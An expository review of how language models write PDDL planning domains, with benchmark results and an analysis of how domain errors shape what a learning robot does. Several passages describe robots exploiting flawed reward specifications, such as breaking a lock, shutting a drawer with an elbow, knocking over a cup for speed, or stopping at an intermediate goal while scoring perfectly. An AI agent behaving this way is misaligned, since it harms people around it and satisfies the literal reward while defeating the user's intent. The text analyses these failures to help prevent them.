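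Most of the other errors make a domain either too permissive or too strict. A missing precondition, a missing delete effect or a false add effect makes it too permissive, and the planner may find plans that fail in the real environment. A superfluous precondition, a missing add effect or a false delete effect makes it too strict, and the planner may find no plan. This holds for domains like the coffee one, where preconditions and goals never require a fact to be false. Running a planner therefore exposes many strict domains, but permissive ones pass this check, as with AgentGen's training tasks.

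### Writing one operator

The smallest version of the task is to write a single operator for an otherwise correct domain. In *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators*, Oswald, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) removed one operator at a time from nine domains and had a language model recreate it from a short English description. The prompt listed the domain's predicates and gave three worked examples from other domains. They tested three sizes of LLaMA, Meta's open model from 2023, each with and without chat training, and the coding model StarCoder.

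A rewritten operator can differ from the original and still work, so it isn't obvious how to score one. One option is the action reconstruction error, which counts the preconditions and effects that appear in only one of the two versions:

ARE(a, a′) = |pre(a) △ pre(a′)| + |add(a) △ add(a′)| + |del(a) △ del(a′)|,

where △ picks out the members of either set that are not in both. Removing `(open ?d)` from the preconditions of `pick-up-pod` gives an error of 1 and lets the robot reach into a closed drawer. Adding `(open ?d)` to its effects also gives an error of 1, but it changes nothing, because the drawer is open already.

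For this reason, Oswald and colleagues prefer a test that compares plans. They take two problems from each domain and use a planner to find the 100 shortest plans for each problem, in both the original domain and the altered one. VAL then checks the plans from each domain against the other. If they all pass, the two domains count as equivalent. A failure proves that the domains differ, but they may still differ if every plan passes. For example, the faulty `pick-up-pod` would pass if the drawer were already open at the start of both coffee problems.

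| Outcome | LLaMA 7B | StarCoder | LLaMA 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 16% | 2% | 0.3% |
| Wrong type, arguments or name | 21% | 18% | 6% |
| No plan found | 47% | 51% | 44% |
| Plans found, but some fail in the other domain | 11% | 16% | 26% |
| Equivalent | 5% | 12% | 25% |

The largest model's operators fitted the domain 94% of the time, but only a quarter of them behaved like the originals. For all three models, the most common outcome was a domain in which the planner found no plan. This suggests errors that make the domain too strict, such as a missing add effect, although a domain that is too strict in some places and too permissive in others would be counted in the same category.

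A 25% success rate for one operator implies a much lower rate for a whole domain. If a model had to write four operators and its mistakes were independent, it would get all four right once in 256 attempts on average. Real mistakes probably cluster, so the actual rate would be higher, but a single wrong operator can still invalidate every plan that needs it.

### Writing a whole domain

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TEXT2WORLD*, asked 16 models to write complete planning domains from English descriptions. The 101 test domains came from public repositories and planning competitions, and computer science graduates wrote the descriptions. These explain the predicates and name the actions but leave out preconditions and effects, which the model has to infer. For example, a model might read that the robot can pick up a key at its current location and have to work out that the robot's arm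 must be empty.

The benchmark records whether a parser accepts the domain, then compares its parts with the original using F1 scores. F1 combines precision P, the share of what the model wrote that belongs there, with recall R, the share of what belongs there that the model wrote:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The model wrote two of the three required preconditions for `pick-up-pod`, omitting `(open ?d)`. Both are correct, so precision is 1, but recall is only 2/3. The F1 score is still fairly high, at 0.8.

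Each model had one attempt, then up to three retries, each after receiving the parser's error messages. The table shows the results before and after the retries, in per cent.

| Model | Parses | Precondition F1 | Effect F1 | Parses after correction | Precondition F1 after correction | Effect F1 after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3 | 57.6 | 58.8 | 89.1 | 65.0 | 67.3 |
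| GPT-4o | 60.4 | 49.3 | 47.8 | 75.2 | 56.4 | 56.7 |
| o3-mini | 54.5 | 36.8 | 39.4 | 84.2 | 50.4 | 53.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.5 | 37.4 | 38.4 | 64.4 | 44.0 | 45.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.6 | 30.2 | 27.5 | 56.4 | 39.2 | 37.7 |

These averages evidently count a domain that doesn't parse as zero, since the models that never produced a valid domain have F1 scores of exactly zero. Dividing by the share that parsed gives the average for valid domains, which better reflects their content. DeepSeek-R1's valid first attempts had an average precondition score of about 80%, the same as the faulty coffee operator. After correction the figure drops to 73%, which means that the 17 domains that parsed only after their syntax was corrected averaged about 44%.

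The benchmark also measures how closely the generated text resembles the original, but this measure is nearly useless. Llama 3.1 70B scored 83.6% for similarity, almost the same as DeepSeek-R1's 84.3%, even though none of Llama's domains parsed.

Hu and colleagues then read the output of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this time with two worked examples in its prompt. They judged 24 of the 101 domains correct. Another 12 had syntax errors, and 65 parsed but differed from the original in meaning or wording. Of the 91 non-syntax errors they labelled, 58% were incomplete or incorrect preconditions and effects, split about evenly between the two, 18% were superfluous preconditions or effects, and 14% contradicted the description. The last 10% were differences that don't change the meaning, so 24 may slightly understate the number of correct domains. Hu and colleagues conclude that models mostly fail by leaving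 out essential preconditions or effects.

Many of those omissions disappear when the description states the conditions. With detailed descriptions, 60.4% of GPT-4o's first attempts parsed, the same as before, but the precondition score among its valid domains rose from about 82% to 92%. GPT-4o could usually write a condition in PDDL when the description stated it, but was less reliable at recognising that an unstated condition was needed.

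### Descriptions in everyday English

People who describe a task to a robot rarely list preconditions. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (Huang and Zhang, 2024) measured how much this matters by having models write both the domain and the problem from descriptions of the same tasks in different styles. The "heavily templated" descriptions translate the PDDL almost word for word, so the entry for picking up a block states that the block must be clear, on the table, and so on. The natural descriptions explain the game as one might to a friend, and never mention that a block must be "clear", because a person understands that you can't pull a block out from under another one.

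This study counts a description as solvable if the planner finds a plan in the PDDL the model wrote, and as correct if that plan also works in the original domain. The table gives both counts out of 100 problems for Blocksworld and for Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages.

| Model | Blocksworld, templated | Blocksworld, natural | Logistics, templated | Logistics, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
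| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 solvable, 84 correct | 83, 81 | 64, 64 | 51, 9 |
| o3-mini | 94, 94 | 79, 68 | 55, 47 | 43, 7 |
| GPT-4o | 89, 89 | 64, 60 | 33, 13 | 20, 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66, 59 | 19, 3 | 26, 0 | 13, 0 |

With templated Blocksworld descriptions, every solvable problem written by the three stronger models was also correct. With natural Logistics descriptions, 42 of DeepSeek-R1's 51 plans were wrong, so judging the model by whether the planner succeeded would have overstated its accuracy more than fivefold. Nearly every model failed on Barman, a cocktail-mixing domain with 12 operators and 13 predicates, even with templated descriptions. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with 10 solvable problems and 2 correct ones.

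A correct plan doesn't guarantee a correct domain either, because a single problem may not expose the domain's errors. So even the lower number in each pair may overstate how many domains were correct.

Huang and Zhang also examined 20 failures by hand for each combination of model and dataset. Every Llama 3.1 failure they examined had syntax errors, and the model repeatedly wrote `preconditions` instead of `precondition`. The open models often swapped the parameters in the preconditions of the stacking operator, as in the table of errors above. GPT-4o made few syntax mistakes, but its operator for lifting one block off another sometimes left out the effect that makes the lower block clear, so the robot could never use that block.

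Of GPT-4o's 20 failures on natural Logistics descriptions, 19 had missing predicates, 17 had wrong preconditions, 9 had wrong effects and 9 had missing parameters. Only one lacked an operator, an error that is easy to avoid because the descriptions name the available actions. These figures cover only failed attempts, so they don't give the error rate over all attempts.

One domain written by Llama 3.1 8B has two errors that affect picking up a block. The pickup operator both deletes and adds the fact that the block is on the table. Under the STRIPS rule, the addition overrides the deletion, so the block stays on the table. Fixing this would not be enough, because the domain has no predicate for holding a block.

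### Errors in goals and initial states

In natural Blocksworld, the problem file was at fault in 18 of GPT-4o's 20 failures and the domain in 2, even though the problem file looks easier to write, since it only lists what is there and what the user wants. The usual mistake was a wrong predicate in the initial state or the goal.

*Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 models on household tasks in two simulators, BEHAVIOR and VirtualHome. Models sometimes mistook an intermediate step for part of the goal. Asked to formalise "drinking water", one included an open freezer in the final state. Goals can also omit necessary conditions. Li and colleagues argue that "put the turkey on the table" means putting the turkey on a plate and the plate on the table, but a model that formalises the literal words leaves out the plate.

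One study attributes such omissions to reporting bias. People don't write down what everyone takes for granted, so models trained on their text tend to leave it out too. The same bias appeared when the models wrote action sequences instead of PDDL. They left out steps such as having a seated character stand up, or opening a closed container before taking something out of it. In the study's breakdown of results, missing steps accounted for 19.5% and unnecessary steps for 14.2%. In TEXT2WORLD, models likewise omitted or garbled necessary conditions far more often than they added unnecessary ones.

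*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces NL-PDDL-Bench, a larger and more recent benchmark that tests only the problem file. The model receives a correct domain and writes the objects, initial state and goal. The benchmark contains about 457,000 solvable problems from 13 domains, with up to 40 objects each. Fixed templates generate the English descriptions. The researchers used 1,000 problems for testing.

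Llama 3.1 8B wrote problems that parsed 76.3% of the time, but the planner could solve only 9.7% of those. A typical error in a Logistics problem is to list the package, the truck and the destination but omit the connection between two places, so the truck can't move. After fine-tuning on examples from the benchmark, 85.7% of the model's problems parsed and the planner solved 80.1% of those. The overlap between the facts it wrote and the correct facts rose from 52.9% to 82.5%. Letting the model then revise its output using the planner's error messages raised the share solved by less than a percentage point.

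Solvability is a particularly weak measure of a goal. The coffee goal with the extra `(open drawer1)` is solvable, and so is a goal that omits the coffee and requires only an open drawer. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compare the resulting plans with reference plans, and report that 80.1% were consistent after fine-tuning. That number is hard to interpret because, by their definitions, the planner solved about 69% of all outputs (0.857 × 0.801), and the consistency rate can't exceed this if the reference problems are all solvable, as they are supposed to be in the benchmark.

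The same doubt applies to their comparison with models that write plans directly. A fine-tuned Llama with a planner succeeded on 78.0% of Logistics problems, while Claude 4.6 succeeded on 56.1% and GPT-5.2 on 42.3% without a planner. If Llama was counted as succeeding whenever the planner solved the problem as Llama wrote it, some of those plans may not deliver the right package.

### Where accuracy stands in 2026

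The best recent result for complete PDDL comes from *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026), in which a language-model agent writes a domain and a problem, runs a parser and a planner on them, and keeps editing for up to 50 steps. A second language-model call comments on the plan. The paper's benchmark, NL-pddlgym, has 711 problems in 23 domains, and the tests used 106 problems from four of those domains. The benchmark's descriptions leave out all predicates, preconditions and effects. A program scores each result by carrying out the plan in a separate environment with the correct rules, so a plan that works only in the model's own domain counts as a failure.

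The table shows results on the 106 problems for several models. It includes NL2Plan, an earlier system that follows a fixed series of steps, and a reduced version of PDDLCoder whose only feedback is a syntax check on its edits.

| System | Model | Doesn't parse | No plan | Wrong plan | Correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| PDDLCoder, reduced | DeepSeek v4 Flash | 12 | 7 | 19 | 68 |
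| PDDLCoder | Gemma 4 31B | 8 | 2 | 31 | 65 |
| PDDLCoder | gpt-oss-120b | 26 | 3 | 21 | 56 |
| PDDLCoder | Llama 4 Scout | 99 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| NL2Plan | DeepSeek v4 Flash | 34 | 5 | 19 | 48 |

Syntax errors are now rare when a good model can use a parser, but some models still struggle with them. Llama 4 Scout often repeated the same invalid edit until it ran out of steps. Domains that have no plan are also uncommon now, though they were the most frequent outcome for the 2023 models that Oswald and colleagues tested. Tools account for part of this improvement, because an agent that learns its domain has no plan can go back and loosen the domain's constraints.

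The remaining error is a domain that produces a plan, but the wrong one. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, the plan was wrong in 9 of the 104 cases where the planner found one, and with Gemma 4 in 31 of 96. In Ring and Peg, a test domain where a robot arm sorts coloured rings onto pegs, models often wrote rules that let the arm move a ring from underneath another. This is a permissive error, like the missing `(open ?d)`.

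A few of the wrong plans may not come from errors in the domain. Another language-model call translates each plan into the action format of the test environment, and when Laule and colleagues gave it plans from correct domains, 1.9% of them failed after translation. At that rate, translation would cause failures in about two of the 106 problems. On the other hand, DeepSeek v4 Flash also wrote most of the English problem descriptions, which may have made the descriptions easier for the model to interpret. The researchers ran each configuration only once.

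The 89.6% figure also depends heavily on PDDLCoder's repeated checking. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 79 of the 106 problems when asked to write plans directly, step by step and without PDDL, far more than NL2Plan did. On this benchmark, a poorly checked domain was therefore worse than having no domain, at least for finding a single plan.

Neither of the 2026 benchmarks tested how well that year's strongest models write PDDL. Laule and colleagues used only open-weight models, and Jiang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 only to write plans. Newer proprietary models may well make fewer mistakes, but we can't estimate how many fewer from these results.

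### Do familiar domains inflate the scores?

Blocksworld and Logistics have been standard examples for decades, and their PDDL is widely available online, so a model that writes a good Blocksworld domain may be reproducing one from its training data. Hu and colleagues tested for this by giving GPT-4 the first 20 tokens of a domain and measuring how much of the rest it reproduced. The overlap averaged 0.47 for domains from earlier studies and 0.04 for those in TEXT2WORLD. This test detects only near-verbatim copying, so it would miss a model that had learned the rules of Blocksworld, such as that a robot arm holds one block at a time, without memorizing the text of a domain.

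Another approach is to disguise the domain. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules of Blocksworld but replaces the names with unrelated words, so that picking up a block becomes "attack" and a clear block becomes a "province". Huang and Zhang found that GPT-4o produced 70 correct plans out of 100 in Mystery Blocksworld, down from 89 in ordinary Blocksworld with the same style of description. Of 20 Mystery Blocksworld failures, 16 had errors in the domain, which suggests that about 24 of the 100 domains were wrong. In ordinary Blocksworld, only 11 attempts failed for any reason, so the familiar names probably helped GPT-4o. Other models did not show the same drop. The score for o3-mini went from 94 to 95, and Gemma 2 9B improved from 10 to 99.

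These mixed results come from templated descriptions, which spell out every precondition and effect, so the model only has to translate what it reads. Memory should matter more when the description is sparse and the model has to supply the missing conditions itself.

Ring and Peg suggests that models make more errors in domains missing from their training data. Laule and colleagues created it for their benchmark, while the other three test domains are classics. When they removed the comments on the plan but kept the parser and planner, PDDLCoder still solved 85% of problems in Tower of Hanoi, 90% in Elevator and 72% in Satellite, but only 40% in Ring and Peg. Hanoi and Ring and Peg depend on much the same physical rule, that you can't move a piece with another on top of it, but the Tower of Hanoi is in every model's training data. With the comments restored, Ring and Peg rose to 93%, so the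 model could apply the rule once the comments drew attention to it. One new domain with 30 problems is too little to estimate how much familiarity inflates the scores, and its description may simply be vaguer than the others. Still, somebody who needs a domain for an unfamiliar machine should expect a first draft to perform closer to 40% than to 85%.

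## What does each kind of error do to the learning agent?

The effect of an error depends on which line of the domain is wrong and how the learner uses that line. We can see this by breaking one line of the coffee domain at a time and training a robot with each broken version in a real kitchen, under two arrangements.

Under guidance, a person checks the machine and gives a reward of 1 for finished coffee. The domain only adds the potential-based shaping from the earlier coffee example. Under specification, nobody checks the machine. The robot trains one skill per operator to achieve that operator's written effects, and the job counts as finished when the goal formula is true. Each plan step takes one time step, and γ = 0.9.

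### One wrong line at a time

Suppose the drawer has a lock with the key in it, and `open-drawer` has no precondition about locks, so the planner returns the usual three steps. Under guidance, turning the key still leaves three steps in the plan, so it earns a shaping reward of 0.3, the same as standing still. The best policy still turns the key, because there is no other way to make coffee, but the robot has to discover this by accident. Under specification, pulling on the locked drawer earns nothing unless the robot pulls hard enough to break the lock, which earns 1. If the robot happens to turn the key before pulling, it also earns 1 and learns the turn as part of the skill.

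Some preconditions are physically necessary for an action, while others are only prudent, such as letting the machine cool before reaching into it. If the domain lacks a necessary precondition, the action fails and the robot gets no reward. If it lacks a prudent one, the action still works, and the reward doesn't reflect the harm.

An occasional obstacle is harder to spot. If someone locks the drawer and takes the key away on three days out of ten, the skill works 70% of the time. The failures look like the result of a clumsy grip, and the operator would still pass a filter like Ada's with a threshold of 0.5.

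A superfluous precondition can leave the planner with no plan, as when `place-pod` requires an empty hand. If `pick-up-pod` requires the lamp to be on, and the domain has an operator for switching it on, the planner still finds a plan, but it has four steps instead of three. Under guidance, the shaping rewards add up to 4 whether or not the robot touches the lamp. Making coffee in three steps has a return of 0.81, compared with 0.73 in four, so the best policy ignores the lamp. Under specification, the robot follows the plan and switches on the lamp every time.

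If `pick-up-pod` lacks the delete effect `(not (in ?p ?d))`, the plan for coffee and the shaping stay the same. When the domain is used as a specification, the result depends on when the skill ends. If the reward covers only the written effects, the robot still learns to hold the pod. But the options Lee and colleagues define also require that any precondition the operator leaves unchanged still holds at the end. The faulty operator no longer changes `(in pod1 drawer1)`, so the robot must hold the pod while it is still in the drawer. If α determines `in` by position, the robot learns to grip the pod without lifting it out. If α never classifies a held pod as in the drawer, no state meets the condition and the skill never earns a reward.

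A planner treats an action's effects as predictions, but a robot rewarded for those effects learns to bring them about. Suppose `pick-up-pod` includes the hallucinated effect that the drawer closes. The robot gets no reward for holding the pod beside an open drawer, so it may learn to push the drawer shut with its elbow. If it had no way to produce the effect, it would never earn the reward, as with the drawer that has no lock in the system by Lu and colleagues. The hallucinated effect doesn't change shaping for the coffee goal, because the number of steps left stays the same.

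An operator can also omit a harmful effect. Suppose a cup stands on the cabinet, a sharp tug on the drawer knocks it off, and the domain has no predicate for cups. A tug takes 10 controller steps and a gentle pull takes 40. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the reward for opening the drawer is worth 0.904 after a tug and 0.669 after a gentle pull, so the robot learns to tug. Guidance doesn't prevent this unless the person who checks the machine also looks at the cup.

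Finally, suppose the language model mistakes an intermediate step for the goal and writes `(holding pod1)`. The planner returns two steps. Under guidance, shaping gives a reward of 2 for picking up the pod and nothing for placing it, so the robot has to learn the last step from the person's reward alone. Until it does, that reward stays at zero, which is a sign that something is wrong. Under specification, the robot learns to pick up the pod and stop there, and its success rate is perfect.

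| Wrong line | Plan | Result under guidance | Result under specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| `open-drawer` ignores the lock | Three steps | Right policy, learned slowly | No reward until the robot turns the key or breaks the lock |
| `place-pod` requires an empty hand | None | Only the person's reward remains | No training |
| `pick-up-pod` requires the lamp | Four steps | Robot ignores the lamp | Robot always switches on the lamp |
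| `pick-up-pod` doesn't delete `in` | Three steps | No change | No change, a pod left in the drawer, or no reward |
| `pick-up-pod` closes the drawer | Three steps | No change | Robot also shuts the drawer |
| `open-drawer` omits the broken cup | Three steps | Broken cup | Broken cup |
| Goal is `(holding pod1)` | Two steps | Last step is slow to learn | Robot stops with the pod in its hand |

The guidance column describes what the robot learns if it trains long enough and is free to leave the plan.

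### Errors that stall training and errors that stay hidden

Training stalls when an error makes the reward or the plan depend on something the kitchen can't provide. When the domain leaves out something the user cares about, the error stays hidden, because the robot can earn the full reward even if it does less than the user wanted or causes damage.

Acting in the real environment exposes many errors about what is possible, but not errors about what people want. This division differs from the one between permissive and strict domains, because both kinds of error can be permissive. With the domain without the lock, the planner finds a plan and gives no warning, but the robot gets stuck at the drawer. When a goal omits a requirement, neither the planner nor the robot's reward reveals the problem.

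A stall is easy to see but hard to diagnose, because a reward that stays at zero may come from a false operator, a faulty classifier in α, or too little exploration. A developer who deletes effects from an operator until the robot starts earning rewards may also delete an effect the user wanted, and that error is no longer visible because the stall is gone.

### A condition under which a faulty domain still works

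Guan and colleagues ask how much can be wrong with a symbolic model before it stops being useful. They call their method Approximate Symbolic-Model Guided Reinforcement Learning, or ASGRL. It comes with a guarantee if the model is a "minimally viable task representation", which means that it meets two conditions:

1. The goal facts are all true together only in states that really are goal states.
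2. At least one route to the goal in the real environment makes facts true in the order given by at least one of the model's plans.

In a plan, fact f comes before fact g if f is true at some step before g first becomes true. The real route must follow this order, but it may contain any number of other steps.

The coffee domain without `(open ?d)` in `pick-up-pod` meets both conditions. In its plan, the robot holds the pod before the machine is loaded, and this is also true of a robot that opens the drawer first. The domain with the unnecessary lamp passes too, because the robot can switch on the lamp and still make coffee. The domain in which `place-pod` requires an empty hand fails because it has no plan.

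The goal has much less room for error. `(holding pod1)` fails the first condition because the robot can hold the pod without having made coffee. If the user wants the pod the right way up, `(loaded pod1 machine1)` also fails, because it is true even when the pod is upside down. A goal that is stricter than necessary can pass as long as the robot can achieve it. For example, adding `(open drawer1)` only restricts the robot to goal states in which the drawer is open.

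Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no way to confirm the conditions from the text of a model. Whether the conditions hold depends on the environment. If the symbolic goal defines the task, the goal states are those in which the goal formula is true, so the first condition always holds. The guarantee then covers reaching one of those states, even if the formula doesn't match what the user had in mind.

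### Landmarks and diverse skills

A model may allow several plans, and the robot can't tell in advance which are right. ASGRL therefore relies on landmarks, which are facts that become true in every plan, and on the orderings that all plans share. If at least one plan is right, these landmarks and orderings are right too.

The correct coffee domain gives the landmarks `(open drawer1)`, `(holding pod1)` and `(loaded pod1 machine1)`, in that order. Without the precondition `(open ?d)`, only the last two remain, so the robot loses a useful hint but doesn't receive a false one.

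Guan and colleagues keep only the landmarks that appear in the preconditions of some operator or in the goal. In their household example, this removes the false effect that the door stays ajar, because no operator requires it. The domain they print for this example also has an accidental error, declaring the predicate `charge` while its operators use `charged`. BLADE's prompt has a similar mismatch.

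Landmarks can't supply information that the model never had. In the household example, the robot may open the door with a full battery or an almost empty one, and `door-open` is true either way. ASGRL deals with this by learning several skills for each landmark and rewarding them for ending in different states. Skill z receives

R(s) = 1 + w · log p(z | s) if the landmark is true in s, and 0 otherwise.

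Here p(z | s) is the probability, estimated from past visits, that skill z led to end state s, and w is a weight. The logarithm is never positive, and the system limits the penalty so that R stays above 0 whenever the robot reaches the landmark.

Suppose two skills, used equally often, both end with the door open and the battery empty. Then p = 0.5 for each, log 0.5 = −0.69, and with w = 0.5 each earns about 0.65. If one of them recharges on the way, it ends in a state the other never reaches, so it earns 1. At γ = 0.99, a detour of up to 42 steps to recharge is worthwhile. The robot therefore has a reason to recharge even though the model has no predicate for the battery.

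A controller then learns which skill to use for each landmark. It receives a reward for reaching the goal, so it can learn that the robot needs both the right key and a charged battery. To speed up learning, Guan and colleagues also give it a bonus whenever a skill reaches its sub-goal.

ASGRL was tested on four tasks, using faulty models written by people. The table shows what went wrong when the agent used the same landmarks but learned only one skill for each.

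| Task | Errors in the model | Behaviour with one skill per landmark |
|---|---|---|
| Household, larger model | Any key opens the door | Takes the nearest key, which is the wrong one |
| Household, smaller model | No key, lock or battery | Opens the door without recharging |
| Minecraft | One piece of wood is enough to make a ladder | Collects one piece |
| Mario | One key is enough, the ladder never breaks, and there is no tube | Wears out the ladder on the way down and leaves the hidden key |

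ASGRL solved all four tasks with high success rates over ten runs. The version with one skill per landmark failed, as did a system that trained a skill for each operator and followed the model's plans. Both succeeded every time when given complete and correct models, so their failures were due to errors in the models rather than the difficulty of the tasks.

Potential-based shaping also failed on these tasks. Its potential was the number of landmarks achieved, so the agent probably got as much reward for picking up the wrong key as for the right one. Shaping didn't change the best policy, but the agent didn't find that policy in the time available.

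ASGRL needs skills diverse enough to cover every difference that matters, but it can't identify which differences matter, so it may also learn skills for trivial ones. In a kitchen, for example, it might learn one skill that leaves a cup upright and another that knocks it over, because these are different end states. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that learning diverse skills may become impractical in very large state spaces with many trivial features. But they did adapt ASGRL to a version of the Mario task in which the agent sees only images. The adapted method groups end states that look alike, and it succeeded 90% of the time.

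### DECKARD: a graph corrected by experience

People made the faulty models in these experiments, but Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023), in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*, tested whether an agent could cope with a language model's errors. Their agent, DECKARD, learns to make items in Minecraft using a graph written by Codex, a code-writing model then offered by OpenAI.

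The graph serves a purpose similar to that of a PDDL domain. Each node is an item, and the links leading to it show which ingredients and tools the agent needs first. A recipe for a stone pickaxe therefore works like an operator whose preconditions are sticks, cobblestone and a crafting table, and whose effect is the pickaxe.

Codex wrote entries for 391 items after being prompted with two worked examples. Nottingham and colleagues compared the entries with the game's real rules and also reported the accuracy for the 37 items involved in making tools.

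| What Codex had to get right | All items | Tool items |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent gathers or crafts the item | 57% | 100% |
| Whether crafting needs a crafting table or furnace | 84% | 96% |
| The ingredients | 66% | 81% |
| The ingredients and their quantities | 55% | 69% |

DECKARD uses this graph to decide what to try next. It marks each item it obtains as verified. It then looks for unverified items that, according to the graph, it can reach from verified ones and that lead towards its target. If the target is a wooden pickaxe, it tries to make a stick and ignores the door. When it obtains a new item, it updates the graph with the link it has discovered. If it has tried all the candidates a set number of times without success, it starts exploring from any verified item.

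This lets the agent recover from a false recipe. For example, Codex wrote that the agent could collect glass without tools or crafting, but DECKARD eventually made glass and added the correct recipe to its graph. The false recipe couldn't mislead the agent about whether it had succeeded, because the game's inventory shows which items the agent has.

With the graph, DECKARD learned to make a stone pickaxe in 2.6 million steps, compared with 32 million without it. The graph reduced the number of steps because DECKARD trained policies only for the items it needed to gather, such as logs and cobblestone. Without the graph, it trained separate policies for an average of 15 items that it could gather from the environment. Both versions reached the same final success rates.

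Nottingham and colleagues also started from a correct graph and added or removed links. DECKARD still learned to make the stone pickaxe faster than the agent without a graph, even when the graph had many errors. But every false link they added made sand an ingredient, which the agent can simply gather. A false link to diamonds would be a harder test, since the agent would have to get an iron pickaxe first.

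Experience also corrects missing ingredients better than unnecessary ones. If the recipe omits an ingredient, crafting fails and the agent has to explore. But if the recipe includes an unnecessary ingredient, the agent gathers it, crafts the item and marks the item as verified. The published pseudocode adds links but has no step for deleting them, so the unnecessary ingredient may stay in the graph. Quantity errors were the most common, and DECKARD often ended up with more ingredients than it needed.

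### Plan4MC: a graph corrected by hand

*Skill Reinforcement Learning and Planning for Open-World Long-Horizon Tasks* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents Plan4MC, which also plays Minecraft with a graph from a language model, in this case GPT-3.5. The graph's entries are closer to PDDL operators. For each skill, the model lists the items the skill consumes, the items it requires but doesn't use up, and the items the agent obtains, all with quantities. Consumed items act as both preconditions and delete effects, required items as preconditions, and obtained items as add effects.

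Yuan and colleagues checked the entries against a Minecraft database and found 6 mistakes in 55 skills, which they corrected before the experiments. One of GPT-3.5's printed replies is missing a precondition, which is probably one of these mistakes. Its entry for an item frame lists the right ingredients, eight sticks and a piece of leather, but doesn't require a crafting table. With this entry, the agent could gather the ingredients and then fail to craft the item frame. Plan4MC makes a new plan after every skill, but it always uses the same graph, so it would probably try the same step again.

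People also designed the skills' rewards without using the graph. One policy learns to find things by covering as much ground as possible, and others learn to gather wood or fight animals. An error in the graph can therefore put skills in the wrong order, but it can't change what each skill learns.

Yuan and colleagues compared Plan4MC with an interactive planner, GPT-3.5, which used the same skills and revised its plan after each one. They also trained an agent on each task without dividing the task into skills. The table shows average success rates for four groups of ten tasks.

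| Method | Cutting trees | Mining stone | Mining ore | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No division into skills | 0.3% | 2.6% | 0% | 17.1% |
| GPT-3.5 as the planner | 26.0% | 6.7% | 3.0% | 24.7% |
| Plan4MC without replanning | 18.3% | 0% | 0% | 13.3% |
| Plan4MC | 41.7% | 29.3% | 26.7% | 32.0% |

Plan4MC had its largest advantage on the mining tasks, which need long plans. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the researchers had corrected its graph against the database but had only added rules to the interactive planner's prompt to prevent common errors. Even with a corrected graph, Plan4MC failed more than half of the time, mainly because its skills were unreliable. Skills such as gathering wood or killing a cow worked between 16% and 71% of the time in tests.

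These results show that a graph drafted by a language model can support long plans after people have corrected it. Unlike DECKARD's results, they don't show how well a learner copes with the mistakes in the uncorrected graph.

### Harm that the domain doesn't describe

In both Minecraft systems, success means having an item, so checking the inventory is enough to detect a false recipe. It wouldn't show whether the agent had destroyed a neighbour's house to get the wood. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) surveys harm of this kind and defines negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. One example is a self-driving car that drives through a puddle at full speed and soaks pedestrians. Driving this way is optimal if the car's objective is to minimize travel time.

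Saisubramanian and colleagues distinguish side effects that prevent an agent from completing its task, which are relatively easy to identify, from those that don't, which are typically hard to identify when designing the system. Similarly, the locked drawer stops the agent from completing its task, so it is easier to identify than the broken cup, which doesn't.

When the same person writes the domain and the goal, they have to think about what the actions change. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise argue in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that this safeguard weakens when a planning model is learned from data and somebody else sets the goal. Their argument seems to apply equally to a domain written by a language model. A user who asks for coffee may not think of the cup, or may expect the robot to have the common sense not to break it. If the domain has a predicate for broken cups,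 the user may not know about it or may misunderstand exactly when it is true. Without such a predicate, even a careful user can't specify in the goal that the cup should stay intact. The operators may also wrongly imply that the cup is safe, so the user sees no need to protect it.

Some remedies let the planner protect things that the goal doesn't mention. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, count every fact that a plan changes without being asked to, and look for the plan with the fewest such changes. In the coffee task, the usual plan makes four unrequested changes:

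- `(open drawer1)` becomes true;
- `(closed drawer1)` becomes false;
- `(in pod1 drawer1)` becomes false;
- `(slot-empty machine1)` becomes false.

If the domain also has an operator for closing the drawer, a plan that ends with it makes only the last two changes. The robot then tidies up even though the goal specifies only coffee.

Counting changes doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, so the same paper also considers what other agents can still do afterwards. In its main example, a truck on its way to a factory leaks oil that blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The direct route makes three of the animals' possible goals unreachable. A plan that cleans up some of the oil leaves only one unreachable, though the raccoon has to take a different path.

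A user who knows what to prevent can state it directly. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz et al., 2022) studies planning with a condition that must stay false throughout the plan, such as a cup being broken. The paper's planner learns during search which states lead inevitably to the forbidden condition.

All these methods need the domain to include the relevant predicates. The truck's planner can reduce the damage only because the researchers included oil in the domain. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise therefore recommend learning more effects of each action than a particular goal requires. For a generated domain, this would mean asking the language model for predicates about cups, floors and people as well as pods. Someone would then have to extend α to recognise these predicates.

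Other remedies can work without the missing predicate, but they require more from people. A planner can offer several different plans, and a user who knows about the cup can choose a safe one. A person can also change the environment, in this case by moving the cup before the robot starts.

The robot could also learn a penalty from human feedback. In a method that Saisubramanian and colleagues describe from their own earlier work, the task keeps priority, but the robot may sacrifice up to a fixed amount of reward to reduce side effects. In the drawer example, the gentle pull reduces reward by 0.235, so the robot would choose it only if the allowance were at least that large. Because the task comes first, they don't recommend this method where side effects could be dangerous. The robot doesn't need to recognise a broken cup if it can observe what leads to the damage, such as the speed of its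 pull, but someone has to notice the broken cup and tell the robot.

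## How are generated domains checked, and what do the checks miss?

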